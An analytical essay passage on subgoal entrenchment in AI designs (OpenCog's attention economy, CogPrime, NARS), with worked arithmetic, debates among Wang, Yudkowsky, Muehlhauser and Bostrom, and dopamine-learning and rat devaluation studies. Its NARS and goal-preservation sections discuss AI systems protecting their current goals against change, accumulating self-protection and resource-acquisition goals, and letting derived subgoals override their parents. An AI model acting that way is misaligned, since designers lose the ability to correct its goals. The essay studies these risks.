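Ikle’ and colleagues designed a second variant of the network, in which every atom should eventually receive as much as it pays. The program averages the absolute difference between income and payments over all atoms and tries to keep this average from rising. After collecting rent, it gives *welfare* to atoms that have paid more than they received, in proportion to their losses. After paying wages, it taxes atoms that have received more than they paid.

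The tax on gains restrains an atom that would otherwise grow richer indefinitely, but the welfare rule could slow the decline of an atom that has stopped being useful. Ikle’ and colleagues describe welfare as a transfer from rich to poor, yet it is based on an atom's current losses, regardless of its wealth. When A has 1,000 units and earns nothing, it loses 15 units a cycle, the largest loss rent can cause at that maximum, so it qualifies for a lot of welfare. A newcomer with 50 units and a wage of 10 pays no rent, so the program treats its whole wage as a gain and may tax it.

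Balanced payments would also preserve existing wealth. If A receives as much in welfare as it pays in rent, it can stay at 1,000 without doing anything. Ikle’ and colleagues warn that such a balance is sometimes undesirable. It is better suited to a memory that should settle on a stored pattern than to a program whose needs keep changing.

For the first variant, they offer a theorem that the network settles into a stable state under some settings. The proof treats an atom's update as two steps. The first subtracts rent and adds a constant wage, and the second applies this function:

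*g*(*s*) = (tanh(shape × (*s* − FocusBoundary)) + 1) / 2

The function rises from 0 to 1 as an atom's STI passes the boundary of the attentional focus, and the shape setting controls how steeply. If the rise is gentle enough, the two steps together bring any two starting values closer together, so repeating them must lead to the same value from any start.

The theorem covers a much simpler system than the design. In the full network, *g* gives the probability that an atom will take part in diffusion, but the proof uses its output as the atom's new STI. The proof also leaves out the transfers between atoms, which could keep A important. Even a complete proof of convergence would not rule out entrenchment, since a network can converge with a useless atom in its focus.

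### What earns a wage

According to the 2013 book, an atom's short-term importance (STI) should reflect the probability that the atom will be useful in the near future. An atom that was very useful in the past but has no further use would then have an STI of zero. Calculating this probability for every atom would take too long, so the program uses currency as an estimate. Goertzel and colleagues say that proving when the estimate will be close to the probability remains an open mathematical problem.

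The main shortcut is to assume that an atom in use now will probably be useful again soon. Processes therefore send stimulus to atoms whenever they use them, whether or not the result helps. Each process has a limited budget, so it cannot create unlimited wages by using more atoms, but using an atom still raises its importance, which leads to more use. This resembles Pólya's urn more than a system that rewards results, although rent makes the effects of early luck less permanent.

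The 2009 paper proposes a better test for the program's reasoner, which draws uncertain conclusions using a system called Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN). The loop works like this:

1. The reasoner chooses an inference step, giving preference to steps that involve atoms with high STI.
2. The program pays those atoms STI and LTI according to how much the step increased the confidence of knowledge in memory.
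3. The attention network updates the importance of the atoms, including by diffusion.
4. The reasoner chooses another step, unless it has finished.

This rewards results, but only local ones. For example, a program meant to please a person called Bob may be reasoning about the colours of its blocks. If it becomes much more confident about which colours tend to occur together, the atoms involved earn good wages. But if Bob doesn't care about colour, the work contributes nothing to the parent goal of pleasing him. Similarly, Minsky's salesman Charles satisfied his manager with an order the firm could not deliver.

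This source of income runs out for any one conclusion, because a nearly certain conclusion cannot become much more certain. But there may be plenty of new conclusions to draw about coloured blocks.

The loop also makes A's leftover importance matter more, because small amounts add up across many idle atoms. An idle atom with 50 units of STI gets one-twentieth of the attention of an active atom with 1,000. But 1,000 such idle atoms have 50,000 units in total, compared with 20,000 for 20 active atoms. If the reasoner chose among all of them in proportion to STI, it would choose an idle atom 71% of the time. Restricting the choice to the attentional focus would avoid this.

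OpenCog's designers also planned to give credit according to the program's actual goals. *Economic Attention Allocation*, a summary of the system by the developer ferrouswheel, describes wages for atoms that contribute to tasks that achieve goals. The 2013 book adds a set of activity tables, which record the atoms that each process used in each cycle and how far each goal was achieved. The program could search these tables for patterns to identify which atoms had actually helped. Goertzel and colleagues expect this method to be highly accurate but to require a lot of computation. They reserve such heavy computation for decisions that involve a lot of resources, since a program that always looked for the best allocation would have hardly any time left for anything else.

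### How goals pay for subgoals

CogPrime, the design for a complete mind that Goertzel and colleagues built around these networks, has a separate mechanism for allocating resources to subgoals. It starts with top-level goals supplied by programmers, called *ubergoals*, such as finding novelty or maintaining enough energy. The reasoner then adopts as subgoals conditions that would make an existing goal more likely to succeed. For example, a virtual dog that needs food may notice that other dogs are often heading towards their food, and adopt the subgoal of following them.

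A goal funds a subgoal by issuing a *request for service*, which is a promise to pay later if the subgoal needs the money to get something done. Suppose playing fetch has a budget of 10 units and requires the program to get a ball and then deliver it. The goal promises both subgoals money on condition that they claim no more than 10 units in total. If two subgoals are alternative ways to achieve the goal, it can promise each of them all 10 units. The first to claim the money gets it, and the goal cancels the other promise. This is efficient, but a familiar subgoal that is ready to act may repeatedly claim the money before an untried alternative can be tested.

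The important safeguard is that a goal can withdraw its promise at any time. An ubergoal also has no STI while its need is satisfied, so it has no new STI to give its subgoals. If the dog is no longer hungry, the goal of finding food should stop giving STI to the subgoal of following other dogs. In principle, this would let CogPrime pass a devaluation test immediately, without waiting for rent to reduce the STI that the subgoal has already accumulated.

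The program has a harder time noticing that a subgoal has stopped helping when the parent goal still matters. Suppose following other dogs led to food on 80 of the last 100 attempts, but the dogs now go somewhere else. If the program simply counted successes and failures, it would need 60 failures in a row to lower its estimated success rate to 50%. With a record ten times as long, it would need 600. Giving recent attempts more weight would shorten the delay.

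Goertzel and colleagues describe a worse case, in which the program forgets why it adopted a subgoal. When that reason becomes obsolete, the program does not detect the change and keeps the link to the parent goal. The subgoal "gobbles up a lot of attentional currency" while doing nothing for the ubergoals, and it may even receive more currency than they do. This is entrenchment in the sense used here, and Goertzel and colleagues call it very bad.

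As a remedy, it proposes adjusting the program's settings so that the program spends a lot of attention on checking its reasons for subgoals and keeping them up to date. That should help, although an obsolete subgoal could crowd out the checks. Under the book's scheduling rules, any process with enough LTI runs at least once every fixed number of cycles, however little STI it has. Giving the same guarantee to a process that checks subgoals would limit how long the checks could be delayed.

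Other parts of the design favour goals that already have currency. One setting gives extra currency each cycle to the goals that had the most in the last one, which makes the program slower to switch goals. The book also discusses letting advanced programs edit their own ubergoals, and suggests promoting a long-term subgoal that consistently receives many requests for service. A promoted subgoal would no longer depend on its parent goal, so if the reason for it was already obsolete, no later check of that reason would remove its currency.

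Goertzel and colleagues would not let immature programs change their ubergoals. They say that this rule of promotion is insufficient by itself, and they want mathematical models of the process before anyone tries it in a capable system. In 2013, they wrote that a science of how ubergoals change "basically does not exist at the moment".

### What the experiments tested

Most of the experiments in the 2009 paper and the 2013 book treat the network as an associative memory. The experimenters store a set of patterns, show the network a damaged version of one, and see whether it recovers the original. Ikle’ and colleagues found that it could store about as many patterns as a *Hopfield network* (a standard neural model of memory) with the same number of nodes and links, but only when they adjusted the network so that each pattern fitted inside the attentional focus.

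A later experiment reported in the book comes a little closer to testing whether old contents give way to new ones. The network stored patterns of 10 by 10 pixels and forgot 1% of its links before storing each new one. Working backwards from the latest pattern, the experimenters recovered an average of 22.6 patterns before one failed, or 26.0 when they added ten nodes to represent whole patterns. Newer patterns therefore push out older ones, but the experiment did not measure whether an old pattern kept receiving processing time after it stopped being useful.

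Another set of experiments tried a more sophisticated way to adjust the links. The networks had to recover patterns of between 16 and 400 pixels from noisy examples. The new method made fewer errors in every trial except one with a small network and little noise, and its advantage grew with the size of the network. Goertzel and colleagues suggest that it could greatly improve the program's ability to shift attention from its current focus to the desired one. That ability would be valuable against entrenchment, but the experiments are only indirect evidence for it, because they didn't test whether the program would give up an old subgoal when its parent goal changed. The method also required too much computation to test on large networks at the time.

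None of the experiments in the paper or the book tests entrenchment. In 2012, Goertzel reported only fairly simple tests of CogPrime's goal management in a virtual world. A direct test would let a subgoal gain importance over many cycles, then satisfy its parent goal and measure how long the subgoal kept its share of processing. Running this test with and without diffusion would show how much of the subgoal's importance comes from associated atoms. A further test could make the old subgoal harmful to its parent goal.

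### The move to Hyperon

*OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes Hyperon, the successor to OpenCog. Hyperon is an almost complete rewrite, designed to run at a larger scale and built around a new programming language called MeTTa. It keeps OpenCog's core theories, and CogPrime remains its historical default model of how a mind should work.

By March 2025, the developers at iCog Labs were rewriting the attention network in MeTTa. Their introduction to the code, *Economic Attention Networks (ECAN)*, describes the same two currencies and the same use of Hebbian links to direct payments. But it gives a stricter condition for paying an associated atom. Atom B should pay atom A when the payment is likely to help A get used and A's use is likely to help B get used. The 2009 formula depends only on whether both atoms are important. Under the stricter rule, B would stop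 paying A once there was no longer any reason to expect A to help B. The program would still have to estimate whether A will help, and that estimate could be wrong or out of date.

Goertzel's view of goals has changed more than the attention network has. He once defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. In the Hyperon paper, he says that the philosopher David Weinbaum (Weaver) made him reconsider. Weinbaum sees an intelligent system as one that maintains itself while trying to become something more. Such a system may pursue a goal for a while before it fades and another replaces it. Goertzel recognizes this in his own life, since he often sets goals and then redefines or abandons them.

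Hyperon should therefore pursue explicit goals and also let new ones emerge from its own activity, which makes it harder to say when a subgoal's independence is a fault. In the 2013 book, a subgoal that had lost its connection to the ubergoals was an error for the program to avoid, but a goal with no surviving parent in Hyperon might also be one of the new goals the designers hope to see.

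## NARS, where derived goals compete as equals

Goertzel and colleagues treated it as a fault when a subgoal persists after the reason for it is gone, and they let a parent goal withdraw its support from a subgoal at any time. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, took nearly the opposite approach in his Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS). In NARS, a derived goal competes for processing time on equal terms with the goal it came from, and no permanent link connects the two.

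Wang designed NARS around an *assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources*. Wang, Li and Hammer explain in *Self in NARS, an AGI System* (2018) that such a system has fixed processing power and storage, and must handle problems that arrive at any moment and accept input on any subject. It can never be sure that its beliefs are complete or correct, so it treats none of them as an axiom.

### How NARS divides its time

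Every belief and goal in NARS has a *priority* between 0 and 1, which governs how often the program works on it. Priority depends on factors such as relevance to the current situation and past usefulness, so NARS allocates processing partly by past usefulness, which might entrench subgoals.

In each cycle, NARS picks a concept, then a task and a belief stored under that concept. It derives whatever follows from the two and adjusts the priorities of everything it used. The choices are random but weighted by priority, so a low-priority goal is still processed occasionally. However, each store has a fixed capacity, and when one is full, a new item replaces the item with the lowest priority. An alternative to an established subgoal can therefore be removed before NARS has tried it.

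Priority also decays, more slowly for more durable goals. A goal that starts with a priority of 0.8 and keeps 90% of it each cycle falls below 0.1 after 20 cycles. If it keeps 99%, this takes 207 cycles. The same rules apply to goals that a user supplies and goals that NARS derives, so a user's goal can fade from memory while a goal derived from it survives.

### How a derived goal gains support

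Suppose a household robot runs on NARS. It has the goal of delivering the post and believes that keeping the hall door open will get the post delivered, so it derives a new goal, to keep the hall door open.

NARS doesn't act on a derived goal immediately. It first records the derivation as evidence in a table of desires for that event. The evidence gives the event a *desire-value*, which consists of two numbers. The *frequency f* is the proportion of the evidence that is favourable, and the *confidence c* depends on the total amount of evidence, *w*:

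*c* = *w*/(*w* + *k*)

The constant *k* is usually 1. NARS combines the two numbers into an expected desirability:

*d* = *c*(*f* − 0.5) + 0.5

An event with no evidence for or against it has a *d* of 0.5. NARS pursues an event when *d* exceeds a threshold, which the designer can set higher to make the program more cautious. *DriftScript* (Brady, 2026) describes a programming language for a current version of NARS that uses the same formula.

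Suppose the request to deliver the post has a confidence of 0.9, the usual value for a user's input, and the belief about the door has a confidence of one third. Both have a frequency of 1. NARS then multiplies the confidences, so the door goal gets *f* = 1 and *c* = 0.3, which corresponds to 0.43 units of evidence.

The user then asks the robot to water the plants, collect the laundry and let the cat in. Each request also leads to the door goal, through a separate belief of the same strength. NARS adds up the evidence:

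| Independent derivations | Evidence *w* | Confidence *c* | Desirability *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 1.29 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1.71 | 0.63 | 0.82 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the robot starts holding the door open after the fourth derivation.

NARS merges two desire-values only if they were derived from separate evidence. If the evidence overlaps, it keeps only the better-supported value. To check for overlap, it gives each conclusion a stamp that lists the inputs behind it. In one of Brady's examples, the program concludes from two inputs that a robin is an animal, and the stamp lists both.

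This check helps limit the suspected loop. Even if the robot derived the door goal forty times from the same request to deliver the post, *d* would stay at 0.65. Eurisko had no such check, so six nearly identical conjectures could push a task to the top of its agenda.

### After the parent goals have gone

If the user then cancels all four requests, the door goal keeps its *d* of 0.82, because the rule for merging evidence has no step for removing evidence. While the door is open, the goal is satisfied and NARS does nothing. But if someone shuts the door, the robot opens it again, although it no longer has any reason to.

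Decaying priority may end this. Once the door goal's priority is low enough, NARS seldom works on it and eventually drops it when the store is full. But new tasks that involve the hall door raise that concept's priority again, even if they have nothing to do with keeping the door open. Wang and colleagues explain that NARS also comes to like an object that regularly appears when its goals are well satisfied, and that it gives more attention to anything it strongly likes or dislikes. This is close to Mill's account of how people come to love money. If the open door regularly accompanied successful errands, it could hold the robot's attention after the errands ended.

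Contrary evidence works faster. Suppose the user asks for a warm house, and the robot derives from this, with a confidence of 0.3, that the door should not be open. The door goal's *d* drops to 0.70, and the robot does not open the door. The more derivations have supported a goal, the more contrary ones it takes to overturn it. After 40 supporting derivations, it takes 10 contrary ones of the same strength to bring *d* below 0.8, and after 400 it takes 100.

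Cancelling the request, however, removes a reason for opening the door without adding contrary evidence. Such evidence can therefore stop a subgoal that does harm, but not one that has merely become pointless.

The check for overlapping evidence can also stop NARS from revising a subgoal that has begun to obstruct its parent goal. Suppose the request to deliver the post is still active, and the robot learns that the open door now blocks the letterbox. It concludes from the request that the door should be shut. But the door goal's stamp already includes the request, which was one of the original reasons for opening the door. If NARS applies its rule strictly, it cannot merge the new conclusion with the old desire-value, and it keeps the old one because that has more support. The subgoal then overrides its own parent goal, which is displacement, until evidence arrives from another source.

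By default, confidence in NARS only rises as evidence accumulates, but Wang and colleagues added an operation called "doubt" that lowers a belief's confidence. A similar operation for desires could remove an obsolete goal, provided the program learned when to use it.

Confidence could also fade automatically. The evidence for an event in NARS is valid only for a limited time. For example, a reason to brake now may not apply in a minute. If the stored confidence fell by 1% a cycle, the door goal would drop below the threshold in 6 cycles. Since confidence can't exceed 1, even a goal with a very large record would take no more than 51 cycles. But NARS would also drop useful long-term goals unless something kept renewing them.

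### What NARS researchers have demonstrated

In *Goal Generation and Management in NARS*, Hahm, Xu and Wang (2021) defend the independence of derived goals as a deliberate choice and compare it with Allport's functional autonomy. They argue that a derived goal is only an educated guess about how to achieve its parent. It may turn out to be useless for that purpose but valuable for another, so NARS should evaluate it on its own merits. They suggest that a derived goal may outlast all its ancestors and receive more processing than they do. A NARS that runs long enough may abandon all the goals it started with.

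In one demonstration, the program has a single goal, to reach a finish line, and its knowledge base includes its ability to jump. When an obstacle blocks the way, it derives the goal of jumping, clears the obstacle and continues to the line. In a second demonstration, a simulated car has one goal to drive forward and another to avoid hitting pedestrians. When a pedestrian appears in the road, the car derives the goals of braking and not driving, and it stops.

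These examples show that NARS can derive a sensible subgoal when it needs one and can settle a conflict between goals quickly, but not what happens to the subgoal afterwards. In a devaluation test, researchers would let the program make many jumps, cancel its goal of reaching the finish line, then put an obstacle in front of it and see whether it still jumped.

The latest research on goals in NARS, Xu's *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (2026), is about avoidance. Xu points out that programmers usually represent avoiding an event as a goal to bring about its absence, which can make NARS do pointless things. In Xu's example, a program has the goal of not being hurt, and pressing a button is usually followed by no hurt, so NARS concludes that pressing it is a good way to avoid hurt. With Xu's figures and the standard formula for deduction, pressing has a *d* of 0.85, so the program may press the button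 for no reason. It may even press when a warning light is on, although pressing then causes hurt 70% of the time. This subgoal is more like the parasite in a classifier system, which received credit for being present when things went well, than an entrenched subgoal, because it was never useful.

To solve this, Xu gives NARS a separate category of *anti-goals* for events it should avoid. Evidence that an action leads to such an event then counts directly against the action. This should make contrary evidence more reliable, but Xu's four test cases cover only telling pursuit and avoidance apart. They don't test whether NARS drops a goal when its parent goal disappears.

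Xu also restates the definition of an event's desire-value as the extent to which the event implies a desired state, which summarizes the system's current goals. When the user cancels the four errands, the desired state changes, so the door goal's *d* of 0.82 is out of date, like an old estimate in Q-learning. But the door goal is also one of the robot's current goals. If it counts as part of the desired state, it contributes to its own desire-value. The definition doesn't settle whether a derived goal with no surviving parent is a mistake.

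### Why Wang thinks alienation is unavoidable

Wang doesn't usually consider it a mistake for a subgoal to outlive the goal it came from. *A General Theory of Intelligence* contrasts NARS with a conventional program, in which a subroutine runs only as part of the routine that called it and never outlives that routine. Wang argues that an intelligent system cannot work like this, for reasons involving both its knowledge and its resources.

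A system with incomplete knowledge will sometimes adopt a subgoal that doesn't help, or that makes the parent goal impossible to achieve. Wang considers allowing only subgoals that the system can prove consistent with its original goals, but argues that this would remove the system's intelligence and leave an ordinary computer program. He is right that record-keeping can't prevent this kind of mistake. But a mistaken subgoal needn't become entrenched, because the system may drop it as soon as it discovers the mistake. A system can also make a subgoal depend on its parent without proving that the two are consistent. CogPrime also reasons with uncertain knowledge, and its subgoals can still lose the funding they get from their parent goals.

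Wang's claim about resources is more directly relevant to entrenchment. He says it would be very inefficient or even impossible for a system to always remember how each goal arose and consider this whenever it works on the goal. In *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* (Wang, 2012), he adds that a system cannot keep a complete record of its derivations.

Wang also thinks alienation does a lot of good. People now enjoy art, music and games for their own sake, although these activities probably began as means to other ends. Many of the best scientists, artists and athletes love the work itself more than the money or fame it brings. He suggests that the motives that distinguish people from other animals are those that have moved furthest from their biological origins.

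This is a good reason not to treat every independent motive as a defect, but the examples are selective. The same process may have produced Mill's miser and Allport's businessman. Some of the motives, such as a child's curiosity, may also never have been means to anything for the person who has them.

The LessWrong entry *Subgoal Stomp* uses nearly the same example to make the opposite point. Evolution favoured survival, status and curiosity because they helped people reproduce, but people pursue them without trying to have as many descendants as possible. People may be glad of this, because they judge it by the motives they now have. Someone who builds an AI to do a job is in evolution's position, and has much less reason to be glad if the AI pursues a different goal.

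### What it costs to keep the link

Storing the links takes little memory by modern standards. If a program has a million goals and records ten parents for each, using 8 bytes per parent, the record takes 80 megabytes. Some robots already keep more than this kind of record requires. *Can you do this? (2020)* describes DIARC, a robot control system that stores each goal it has pursued in a tree, along with the actions it took. It keeps this information after the goal has ended so that the robot can answer questions about what it did. This suggests that partial records are practical. It doesn't prove that a complete record would be practical for NARS, because a general reasoner might derive far more goals than a robot has.

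NARS already stores part of the information, since its stamps list the inputs behind each conclusion. Wang and colleagues describe a version of NARS that can detect which task it derived from which, and can later use this to answer questions about where a conclusion came from.

NARS could use such a record to withdraw support from a derived goal when its parent is removed. Merging adds up amounts of evidence, so the program could subtract the parent's contribution. If the user cancels one of the four errands, the evidence for the door goal falls from 1.71 to 1.29 and *d* falls to 0.78, which is below the threshold. If the user cancels all four, *d* returns to 0.5. The robot would have to store how much each errand contributed, but it wouldn't have to prove that the door goal was useless.

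Keeping everything up to date takes more computation than storing it. The door goal may have led to further goals, such as finding a doorstop, and those may have led to others. Cancelling one errand, or changing one of the beliefs that connect these goals, could require changes to all of them. If every goal has three parents and the chain is ten steps long, up to 59,049 routes can lead from a subgoal to the top. A program could visit each shared ancestor only once, but doing this in every cycle could still take considerable computation.

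In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) proposed that the program use quick local rules to invent a plan, then check the whole route from subgoal to top goal only once, before a major action. He thought this check would take trivial time on fast hardware. He also proposed recording where each mental shortcut came from, so that the program could discard the shortcut when the subgoal behind it became invalid. He predicted that this would never slow a well-designed system by more than 1%, though no such system existed to test the prediction.

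A program that checks only before major actions might hold a door open thousands of times without checking, because each time is a minor action. Yudkowsky's method would therefore protect better against a disastrous subgoal than against one that slowly wastes time.

Other designers of goal-driven agents also build in ways to manage old goals. *Goal Operations for Cognitive Systems* lists checking whether a goal is still useful among the basic abilities an agent should have. The agent in *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) keeps its goals in a stack, so when a new goal interrupts an old one, the old goal keeps its place and the agent can return to it later. In NARS, the original goal can fade while the agent works on something else, and the stack prevents this. But a stack records only the order of the goals, so the agent needs another way to tell whether an old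 goal has lost its purpose.

Wang's point that a system may need a subgoal again is a better argument against dropping it as soon as its parent goal is gone. If the robot gets new errands tomorrow, it will have to derive the door goal four more times before it acts. But the robot can give up the desire to open the door and keep its belief that an open door helps with errands. It then doesn't open doors needlessly between errands, and it needs only a few extra cycles of reasoning when they return. Keeping the desire is worthwhile only when deriving it again would take too long, for example in an emergency.

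So forgetting the link between a derived goal and the goal it came from is a choice about how to spend resources, and limited resources don't force it on every system. Some entrenchment is probably unavoidable, because no finite program can check everything all the time. The amount depends on how often the program checks, and NARS is designed to almost never check.

### Would a capable agent prevent it?

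Yudkowsky defined a subgoal so that alienation would count as an error. A subgoal is desirable only as long as its parent goal is desirable and the system still predicts that the subgoal will lead to it. He criticized designs in which desirability spreads by association. Suppose a program values loud noises and detects that lightning accompanies thunder. It might come to value bright flashes too, and switch its monitor on and off even though this makes no noise. The criticism doesn't apply to how NARS derives goals, because that depends on beliefs about what leads to what. It applies in part to how NARS comes to rate objects as desirable, because those ratings help direct its attention.

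He also argued that an AI would protect its top goals. An AI chooses actions by how well they serve its current goals, and giving itself different goals would usually serve the current ones badly. *Subgoal Stomp* states more strongly that a sufficiently intelligent system "will not allow its goals to change".

Wang debated this in April 2012 with Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute. In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012), Wang argues that an adaptive system's goals will change with its experience, whatever goals its designers give it. He concludes that making an AI safe mostly means educating it well, as with a child. Muehlhauser accepts that an AI's instrumental goals will change, but not that its final goals will. He cites Nick Bostrom's argument that an agent has a reason to keep its present final goals from changing, because it is more likely to achieve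 them if it still has them later.

Wang had not been able to get Bostrom's paper and guessed that it made additional assumptions. Muehlhauser offered to send it and later repeated the argument. Wang then ended the exchange, saying that both positions were clear, so the dialogue does not reach the main disagreement.

Wang and Bostrom divide goals differently. Wang classifies goals by origin, with original goals coming from outside the system and derived goals produced by the system itself. A final goal in Bostrom's sense is one that the agent pursues for its own sake, and it has authority over the agent's other goals. NARS gives none of its original goals that authority, so when the door goal gains strength, there is no higher goal to stop it.

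Bostrom's argument therefore doesn't show that a system like NARS would keep its goals. It applies to an agent that already has final goals, can foresee what would change them, and has the resources to prevent it. Even such an agent can fail to prevent entrenchment, because it happens gradually. No single derivation of the door goal looks like a change of values, and the agent may never reach a point where it could decide against one.

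The argument also applies to whatever goals an agent has when it becomes capable enough to protect them. If a subgoal has already displaced its parent by then, the agent has the same reason to preserve the subgoal, and greater capability could make the entrenchment permanent. Yudkowsky saw a related danger, that programmers might specify an AI's top goals wrongly, so he listed preserving the current top goals among the tendencies designers should avoid. He wanted an AI to preserve the standards by which it could correct its goals.

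Wang's safeguard is to have many goals that restrain one another. In *Motivation Management in AGI Systems*, he accepts that an AI will probably derive goals such as protecting itself and acquiring resources. He thinks designers should stop these goals from becoming dominant but needn't stop them from forming. This is sensible, but the arithmetic of NARS makes it difficult. Acquiring resources helps with almost everything, so it can collect independent evidence from many parent goals. Twenty-one derivations with a confidence of 0.3 each give it as much evidence as a user's request with a confidence of 0.9. One more gives it a higher desire-value than any of the goals it serves, and NARS generally settles conflicts in favour of the goal with the higher desire-value.

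### Goals that others depend on

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has questioned whether the line between instrumental and final goals makes sense. He compares goals to genes. The gene for chlorophyll came early in plant evolution, and so many other genes now depend on it that evolution can't easily replace it. Someone could describe it as a final goal of plant evolution and the other genes as means of passing it on. That description would make good predictions, since later genes do tend to help the chlorophyll gene survive, even though evolution has no such final goal.

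Ngo thinks human values develop similarly. People begin with a few values and find strategies for achieving them. These strategies become entrenched and give rise to further strategies. On this view, it is better to ask which goals have power over others, and which are easiest to replace, than to sort them into means and ends.

This describes NARS quite well, because an old derived goal there differs from an original one only in its history. But the distinction Ngo rejects can still be useful. A devaluation test can show whether someone eats vegetables only for her health, without any theory about which goals are final. Some motives will fall in between, such as those of someone who took a job for the money and now partly enjoys it. People often do a job for years without coming to love it, so strategies don't always become goals in their own right.

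The analogy with genes does point to a cause of entrenchment that NARS lacks. The gene for chlorophyll survives because removing it would break everything built on top of it, whereas the door goal survives because of its accumulated evidence, and NARS would lose nothing by deleting it. A subgoal can become entrenched like the gene if a system organizes its other plans around it. For example, a company may open an office in a city to serve one large client, then hire staff there and sign contracts with local suppliers. If the client leaves, the office loses its original purpose, but closing it would disrupt much of the company's other work. Letting old credit decay wouldn't solve this, because the office no longer depends on its past usefulness. The company would have to move the other work first, and it may reasonably decide that this costs more than keeping the office.

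## How the brain comes to value a means

Mill thought people come to love money because it so often accompanies the satisfaction of other desires. Neuroscientists now have a more exact version of this idea, a learning rule under which anything that reliably predicts a reward takes on some of the reward's value. The rule also removes that value when the reward stops coming, so it can explain why people want money, but not why a miser still wants it when he no longer wants anything it buys.

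### Reward prediction errors

A *reward prediction error* is the difference between what an animal expected and what it got, including any change in what it can now look forward to. The standard formula is

δ = *r* + *γV*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

Here *V*(*s*) is the value of the animal's present situation, meaning the total reward it expects from then on. The reward *r* arrives as the animal moves into the next situation, *s*′. The discount *γ* and the learning rate work as they do in Q-learning, but the correction is applied to *V*(*s*) rather than to the value of an action.

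*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes how Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague connected this formula to the brain in 1997. In recordings from macaques, 55% to 80% of midbrain dopamine neurons behaved much as the formula predicts. They fired more after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted a reward, and less when an expected reward failed to arrive. A fully expected reward didn't change their firing rate.

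Later experiments showed that dopamine can cause learning. Once an animal knows that one cue predicts food, it learns little about a second cue added to the first, because the food no longer surprises it. Psychologists call this *blocking*. When researchers activated rats' dopamine neurons during a blocking experiment, the rats did learn about the second cue.

The formula doesn't fit everything dopamine does, such as helping animals learn connections that involve no reward. Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers either to improve the theory considerably or to abandon it. Even so, it is the best-tested account of how something that merely leads to a reward becomes valuable.

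### From the food back to the tone

Suppose a rat hears a tone, then sees a light, then gets food worth 10. The tone comes at unpredictable times, so assume the waiting period before it keeps a value of 0. The learning rate is 0.5 and *γ* is 0.9.

On the first trial the food is completely unexpected, so the error is 10 and the light's value rises to 5. On the second trial the light already has value when it comes on, so the error at that moment is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and the tone's value rises to 2.25.

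| Trial | Error at the tone | Error at the light | Error at the food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 7.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Eventually the light is worth 10 and the tone 9, and nearly all the surprise comes at the tone. In recordings from animals, the burst of dopamine activity similarly moves during training from the reward to the earliest cue that predicts it, according to *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning*.

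### A cue that rewards new behaviour

Once the tone has value, it can reward behaviour that has never led to food, an effect called *conditioned reinforcement*. Suppose the experimenters give the trained rat a new lever that switches on the tone, and the light follows as before. The first press takes the rat from a situation worth 0 to one worth 9. This produces an error of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, almost as large as the error the food produced on the first trial.

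Now suppose the experimenters stopped providing food when they introduced the lever. The same rule gives these values:

| Presses so far | Value of pressing | Value of the tone | Value of the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 6.1 | 6.8 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 6.1 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Over the first two presses, the rat becomes keener on the lever even though it leads to no reward. By then the light has lost three-quarters of its value, and soon the tone and then the lever lose value too. With a learning rate of 0.05, the light would take about 14 presses, instead of one, to lose half its value, but all three values would still fall towards zero.

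The learning rule can therefore lead the brain to value a new means after its purpose has gone, but it cannot sustain that value for long, so lasting entrenchment needs an additional cause.

A behaviour may persist because it prevents the person or animal from discovering that the behaviour is no longer necessary. Suppose someone presses a pedal whenever a warning signal appears, and this prevents a shock. She expects no shock after pressing and gets none, so the prediction error is zero. If the shock machine breaks, she still gets no shock after pressing, and she may go on pressing for years.

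Drugs may prevent the correction in another way. Some researchers have proposed that a drug that directly raises dopamine produces a positive error no matter how much reward the user expects. If every dose produced an error of at least 2, with a learning rate of 0.5, the value of taking the drug would rise by at least 1 each time, without limit. Dudhabhate and Costa note that researchers still disagree about whether this explains addiction.

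A third possibility is habit. After enough repetition, a cue might trigger an action without the animal considering what the action will achieve. Researchers have tested this possibility more than the others, mostly with the devaluation test.

### Rats that kept pressing the lever

Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets, then made some of them ill after they ate the pellets. In a later test, when the lever delivered nothing, these rats pressed it less than rats whose illness had not followed the pellets.

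In 1982 Adams compared rats that had pressed a lever for 100 food pellets with rats that had pressed for 500. After devaluation, when the rats no longer liked the pellets, the 100-pellet group pressed less, but the 500-pellet group pressed as often as rats that still liked them. This is the classic evidence that repetition can turn a purposeful action into a habit, and it looks a lot like entrenchment through past usefulness.

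But the test shows only that the rats had not adjusted their behaviour before they had a chance to relearn. They might have stopped pressing if the lever had kept delivering pellets they now disliked.

A means can also become outdated without such long training. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, taught 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After one session in which this earned sucrose, half the rats received an injection that made them ill straight away, and the others received it six hours later. In a test without sucrose the next day, the rats injected straight after the session performed the second action less than the others, but the first action just as often.

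In a second experiment, half the rats tasted the sucrose again before the test, which let them learn that they now disliked it. These rats performed the first action less. The rule in the tone example can't explain this, because the rats hadn't repeated the chain and so had no errors to pass back along it. They seem to have known that the first action led to sucrose, but they needed to experience its new value before they could use that knowledge.

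When sucrose became available again in the first experiment, the rats whose illness had been immediate soon reduced both actions. So the value of the earlier action, which was further from the reward, had stayed out of date only until the rats had the relevant experience. In the bucket brigade, too, the rule furthest from the reward was the slowest to lose its strength.

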